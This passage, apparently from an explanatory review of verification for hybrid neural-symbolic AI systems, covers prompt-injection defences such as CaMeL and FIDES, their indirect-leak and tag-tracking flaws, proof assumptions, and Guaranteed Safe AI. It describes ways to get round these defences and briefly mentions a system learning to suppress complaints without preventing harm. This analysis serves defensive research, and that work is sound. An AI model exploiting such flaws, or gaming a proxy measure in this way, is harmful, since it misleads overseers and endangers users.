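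Shi and colleagues had already attacked the rule-writing model in their own adaptive tests, and Narisetty and colleagues report that 0.5% to 4.2% of those attacks succeeded. Neither team's attacks came close to the 90% success rates against text-based defences. These results are encouraging, but they don't show what a well-resourced attacker could do.

Other researchers have found weaknesses by studying the interpreter instead of writing more persuasive text. The CaMeL paper demonstrates two ways the system can leak information without sending it directly. Suppose, for example, that a program sends a routine message only if a private file mentions a merger. The message contains nothing private, but anyone who sees it arrive learns about the merger. FIDES doesn't prevent such leaks either, because its guarantee covers only the direct flow of data.

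Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, warn that systems that track information flow are easy to get wrong at their boundaries. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe a flaw that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL's interpreter. Their own repaired version inherits it. Suppose a program starts with the value "approved" and changes it to "refused" if a supplier's letter mentions a dispute. If the supplier deletes the mention, the value stays "approved" and keeps its trusted tag, even though the untrusted letter determined the outcome. A policy that relies on the tag would then allow the payment. Garby and colleagues built a replacement interpreter that carries labels through every step of a program.

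Developers can fix these tracking flaws in code. An attack that uses only permitted actions is harder to rule out, because the check allows those actions. A false deadline in the meeting notes would be enough for such an attack on the assistant that emails Ben. Narisetty and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, but they name it as their next experiment.

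## What can be proved about a hybrid system, and what do the proofs leave out?

Like CaMeL's guarantee, every proof about a hybrid covers only certain failures. The general form is

for everything the threat model lets an adversary do: if the world behaves as model W describes, and the network meets assumption A, then specification S holds

The proof establishes only this "if … then" statement, so it can be valid even if W or A is false, or if S leaves out something the owner cares about.

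### One proof and three ways around it

Suppose a warehouse robot travels at 2 metres a second and uses a neural network to look for people. A rule makes it brake as soon as the network reports someone within 3 metres. Its designers write down:

- W: braking takes 2 metres a second off the robot's speed every second. People come into view at least 3 metres away and walk at no more than 1.5 metres a second.
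- A: the network reports everyone within 3 metres, even if an attacker slightly alters every pixel of the camera image.
- S: the robot never touches anyone while it is moving.

The robot stops in one second and travels 1 metre while braking. A person walking straight towards it covers at most 1.5 metres in that time. Together they close at most 2.5 of the 3 metres between them, which proves that they don't touch before the robot has stopped.

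An attacker can get around this proof without finding a mistake in it. Oil on the floor could halve the braking, which would make W false. The robot would then need two seconds and 2 metres to stop, and a person can walk 3 metres in that time, so the two could collide. A jacket with a printed pattern could hide its wearer from the network, which would make A false because the pattern changes the image by more than the proof allowed for. The attacker could also stand in the robot's way so that it stops and blocks a fire exit, and S would still hold because the robot has touched nobody.

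### Carrying bounds through the rules

Nobody can fully prove an assumption like A, because there is no formal definition of which pixels show a person. Researchers can instead certify individual images against small changes, as in the primate test.

Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, did this for networks whose outputs feed into logical rules. In their driving example, one network estimates the probability r that a dashcam image shows a red light and the probability c that there is a car in front. Another network chooses between braking, with probability b, and accelerating, with probability a = 1 − b. The rules require the car to brake for a red light or a car in front, and never to brake and accelerate together. The probability that the rules hold is

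P = b + a × (1 − r) × (1 − c)

Braking always satisfies the rules, and accelerating satisfies them only if there is no red light and no car in front.

The verifier starts with the range of values that each pixel could take under attack. It calculates the range that each number inside the networks could take, layer by layer, until it has ranges for a, b, r and c. It then calculates a range for P by applying the additions, subtractions and multiplications in the formula to those ranges. If the lower limit of P is above 0.5, the verifier certifies the image.

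Suppose b could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, a from 0.1 to 0.4, r from 0.3 to 0.4 and c from 0.7 to 0.9. The calculated limits are

lowest P = 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.606

highest P = 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.984

The true range is narrower, from 0.624 to 0.921, because a and b always add up to 1, which the calculation does not take into account. The method is therefore sound but incomplete. Any certificate it issues is correct, but it may fail to certify an image that no permitted attack can affect.

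Computing exact limits would take much more work. The extremes of P occur when every network output is at one end of its range, so an exact method may have to try every combination of ends, and 30 outputs give more than a billion combinations. For each one, it also has to add up the probabilities of all the situations in which the rules hold. Manginas and colleagues show that the exact task is NP^#P-hard, which roughly means a search through exponentially many candidates with a difficult count for each. They do the hard part of the counting once, by compiling the rules into a circuit in advance, and avoid the search by accepting slightly loose limits.

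The fast method lost little precision in the tests. One task was to add handwritten digits when each pixel could change by up to 0.001. The fast method certified 76.67% of five-digit sums, compared with 78.31% for a slower method that used exact limits for the logical part. With changes of up to 0.01, the slower method did not finish any five-digit sums in 72 hours.

The driving test used two six-layer networks and images of 240 by 320 pixels. Each image took about 0.09 seconds.

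| Largest change to any pixel | Images certified |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

These changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do, one step on the ordinary 0 to 255 scale is about 0.004. The largest change in the table is smaller than that, so an ordinary image file couldn't record it. The attacks on road signs described earlier changed pixels by 8 steps or more. Manginas and colleagues expect that proofs could cover much larger changes if networks were trained to be easier to verify.

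A certificate also shows only that the networks' outputs are consistent with the rules, because the specification is defined on those outputs. As with reasoning shortcuts, the outputs can be consistent with the rules and still be wrong. Suppose an attack lowers r and c to 0.05 and raises a to 0.95. P is then about 0.91, so the outputs imply that the rules very probably hold, even if the car is about to run a red light.

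### Games between agents with neural perception

Certificates for single images don't cover an opponent who also acts. Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) modeled that case in *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, using two agents that perceive their surroundings through neural networks and choose actions by symbolic rules. The game is concurrent because both agents act at the same time, and stochastic because chance affects what happens next.

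In one example, two vehicles move around a square with two parking spots. A network maps exact coordinates to one of 16 grid cells, and each vehicle can move up, down, left or right, or park. The aim is to compute the total reward that one vehicle can guarantee itself whatever the other does, with later rewards counting for less.

One solution method is value iteration. It gives every state of the game a provisional value V and keeps updating it:

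new V(s) = value of a one-round game with payoffs r(s, a₁, a₂) + β × expected V(next state)

Here r is the immediate reward when the vehicles choose actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, and β is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can solve each one-round game. If every round gave the first vehicle a reward of 1 and β were 0.9, the successive estimates would be 1, 1.9, 2.71, approaching 10.

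A vehicle can be at infinitely many points, so a program can't update the value of each point separately. Yan and colleagues divide the space into a finite number of regions, based on where the network's output changes, and give each region a single value. They prove that the estimates converge to the true value of the game. Their other method, policy iteration, alternates between the two players' choices and doesn't have to solve a one-round game at every step.

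The result is an approximately optimal strategy, together with an estimate of the reward it guarantees against any opponent in the game. The calculation uses the actual network, so it includes the network's mistakes, such as assigning a point to the wrong cell. But the estimate doesn't cover an opponent who feeds the network false coordinates, because the game doesn't include that move. The method also requires the agents to have directly opposed interests and full knowledge of the game's state, so it wouldn't suit poker or Diplomacy.

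For agents whose interests partly coincide, Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe correlated equilibria, in which the agents follow a shared signal. In their intersection example, the signal could tell the second car to wait half the time and the other two cars to wait the rest of the time. No driver gains by ignoring the signal, and it prevents crashes caused by drivers following different equilibria. An attacker might be able to forge the signal, though, so the proof must also assume that it is genuine.

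### How much computation an equilibrium takes

Gutierrez's *Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studies how hard such games are to analyse in general. Each agent has a goal written in logic, and its payoff is the probability that the goal is true according to its neural networks. For example, an agent's goal might be to take a safety measure while the temperature is safe and there is no fault. If its network gives a 93% probability of a safe temperature and an 8% probability of a fault, and the agent reliably carries out the measure, its payoff is 0.93 × 0.92, or about 86%.

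The agents' perception can change which behaviour is stable. Suppose each of two agents wants to be the only one to act. If each is certain of its own action but unsure of the other's, the only equilibrium is for both to act. If their networks rate every action as 50% likely whatever the agents choose, no choice affects anyone's payoff, and every combination is an equilibrium. An attacker who can alter the agents' perception might therefore change their behaviour without changing their goals or rules.

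Gutierrez also considers games with a fixed number of rounds, and finds that it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether such a game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies that remains an equilibrium from every point the game could reach. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Looking ahead in a game is a typical example, because a program can explore one line of play at a time and store only that line, but 40 rounds with two choices each give about a trillion lines. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in the class, so a fast method for it would solve all the others quickly too. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

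The proof that the problem is this hard seems to contain a mistake. It uses a game in which two players take turns setting variables, one trying to make a formula true and the other trying to make it false. One step in the proof is the claim that this game has an equilibrium only if the first player can force a win. But a finite game in which players move one at a time and see every move always has a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which can be found by working backwards from the last move. The construction does show that working out who wins under best play is PSPACE-hard, and that question is more useful for security than whether an equilibrium exists.

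Such results describe the hardest cases, and a particular system may be much easier to analyse. Gutierrez expects, but does not prove, that games with no limit on the number of rounds are undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm could settle every case.

### Letting a language model guess the strategy

A program can sometimes avoid an exhaustive search by guessing an answer and checking it. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics*, Aruta, Malvone and colleagues (2026) used a language model to guess strategies and a model checker to check them. They worked in NatATL, a logic for claims such as "these agents have a strategy of complexity at most k that always achieves the goal".

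A strategy here is an ordered list of rules for each agent, and its complexity is the total size of the conditions. A guard robot's list might be:

1. if the alarm is on, lock the door
2. if a visitor is waiting, open the door
3. otherwise, wait

The robot follows the first rule whose condition is true. Checking a list of rules is fairly easy. The checker removes every action the list rules out, then confirms that all the remaining paths achieve the goal, whatever the other agents do. Finding a list that works is harder, because the number of possible lists grows exponentially with k.

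In their system, the open model Qwen3-32B reads a description of the game and proposes a strategy. The checker either accepts it or reports what is wrong so that the language model can try again. As with AlphaProof, bad proposals waste time but don't affect soundness, because only the checker determines whether a strategy passes. If one proposal in ten were right, the system would need ten attempts on average, and if none were right, it would never find a strategy but still wouldn't accept a false one.

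The team built a dataset of 4,211 problems and reports 92% accuracy on the 1,411 it used for evaluation. In 41 of the 113 errors, the checker rejected the model's final proposal, and in the other 72 the model produced no valid strategy although one might have existed, so none of the errors was a false guarantee. The 92% figure leaves out 51 further problems on which the model ran out of space before finishing its answer. Counting those as failures would lower accuracy to about 89%.

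The system handled games with up to 50 states, 11 cooperating agents and a complexity limit of 100, in about 200 seconds. An earlier tool that searches exhaustively ran out of time at 14 states. However, an exhaustive search can prove that no strategy exists if it finishes. The new system guesses strategies, and it can prove that none exists only when a simpler check shows that even a strategy with no complexity limit would fail.

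A certified strategy works against every possible opponent in the game, which is a stronger result than any number of wins against trained adversaries. But someone has to specify the game first, and a game with 50 states is very small.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes guarantees of this form for far more powerful systems. Each system would have a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification according to the model. The AI itself could be a network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can show that its outputs are safe.

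They argue that testing alone can't provide enough assurance, especially when people try to break the system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

The guarantee need not be absolute. It could instead be a limit on the probability of harm, which can allow for errors in the world model. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. If the verifier proves that the system is safe according to the model, then

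probability that the system is safe in reality ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is one in a million, a thousand steps are safe with probability at least 99.9%. If ε is one in a thousand, that lower bound falls to about 37%. Against an adversary, ε also has to hold in the situations the adversary chooses.

People can probably write an adequate specification for some tasks. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably refuse a login without the right credentials, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Engineers can specify that a self-driving car must avoid collisions even if they can't define what a pedestrian looks like to its camera.

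Proving that a chatbot never gives harmful advice is much harder, because whether advice causes harm depends on facts about the person and the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm. Developers could instead measure something easier, such as the number of user complaints, but a system that optimises heavily for few complaints may learn to prevent complaints without preventing harm.

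### When the world is too complex to model

The main objection is that nobody can write an accurate enough world model or specification for open-ended settings. Dalrymple and colleagues reply, on world models, that a model can include its own uncertainty. For human behaviour, it could list everything a person might do, and the system would have to be safe in every case. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would need accurate predictions, so if such an AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be too. Finally, they say every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

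The last reply is right, and explicit assumptions are easier for outsiders to challenge, but they can still be false. The argument from dangerous plans is weaker, because an attacker needs to predict the world only well enough for one plan to work, while a guarantee has to cover every plan. Allowing for everything a person might do also limits what the robot can do. If the warehouse model lets people run at any speed, the robot has to stay still to guarantee that it never touches anyone while moving.

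Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most other approaches to safety also need specifications. They expect AI to help by proposing candidate specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict.

A later post defending the proposal, *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, drew a comment asking how anyone could model human psychology cautiously enough, or specify that an AI must not exploit it. Another commenter called it "risible" to claim that researchers will be able to specify and verify non-trivial safety properties. This commenter supported monitoring systems while they run, but thought monitoring would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

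That last point overlooks that the guarantee is conditional. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitoring because it can reveal that the world model is wrong, and a simpler, trusted backup would then take over. In the warehouse, a sensor could detect that the robot is braking too slowly and trigger a lower speed. In a separate exchange, a critic thought the approach promised a failure rate of zero, and Agustin_Martinez_Suñe pointed out that the specification can allow some probability of harm.

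Dalrymple was at ARIA, a British government research funding agency, when the proposal appeared, and ARIA has funded projects that could test it. The US defence research agency DARPA set up a programme on hybrid systems, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning.

Even a narrow guarantee depends on its model of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. As one remedy, they discuss extending the proofs to the hardware, starting with simple sensors and memory chips that would reveal tampering.
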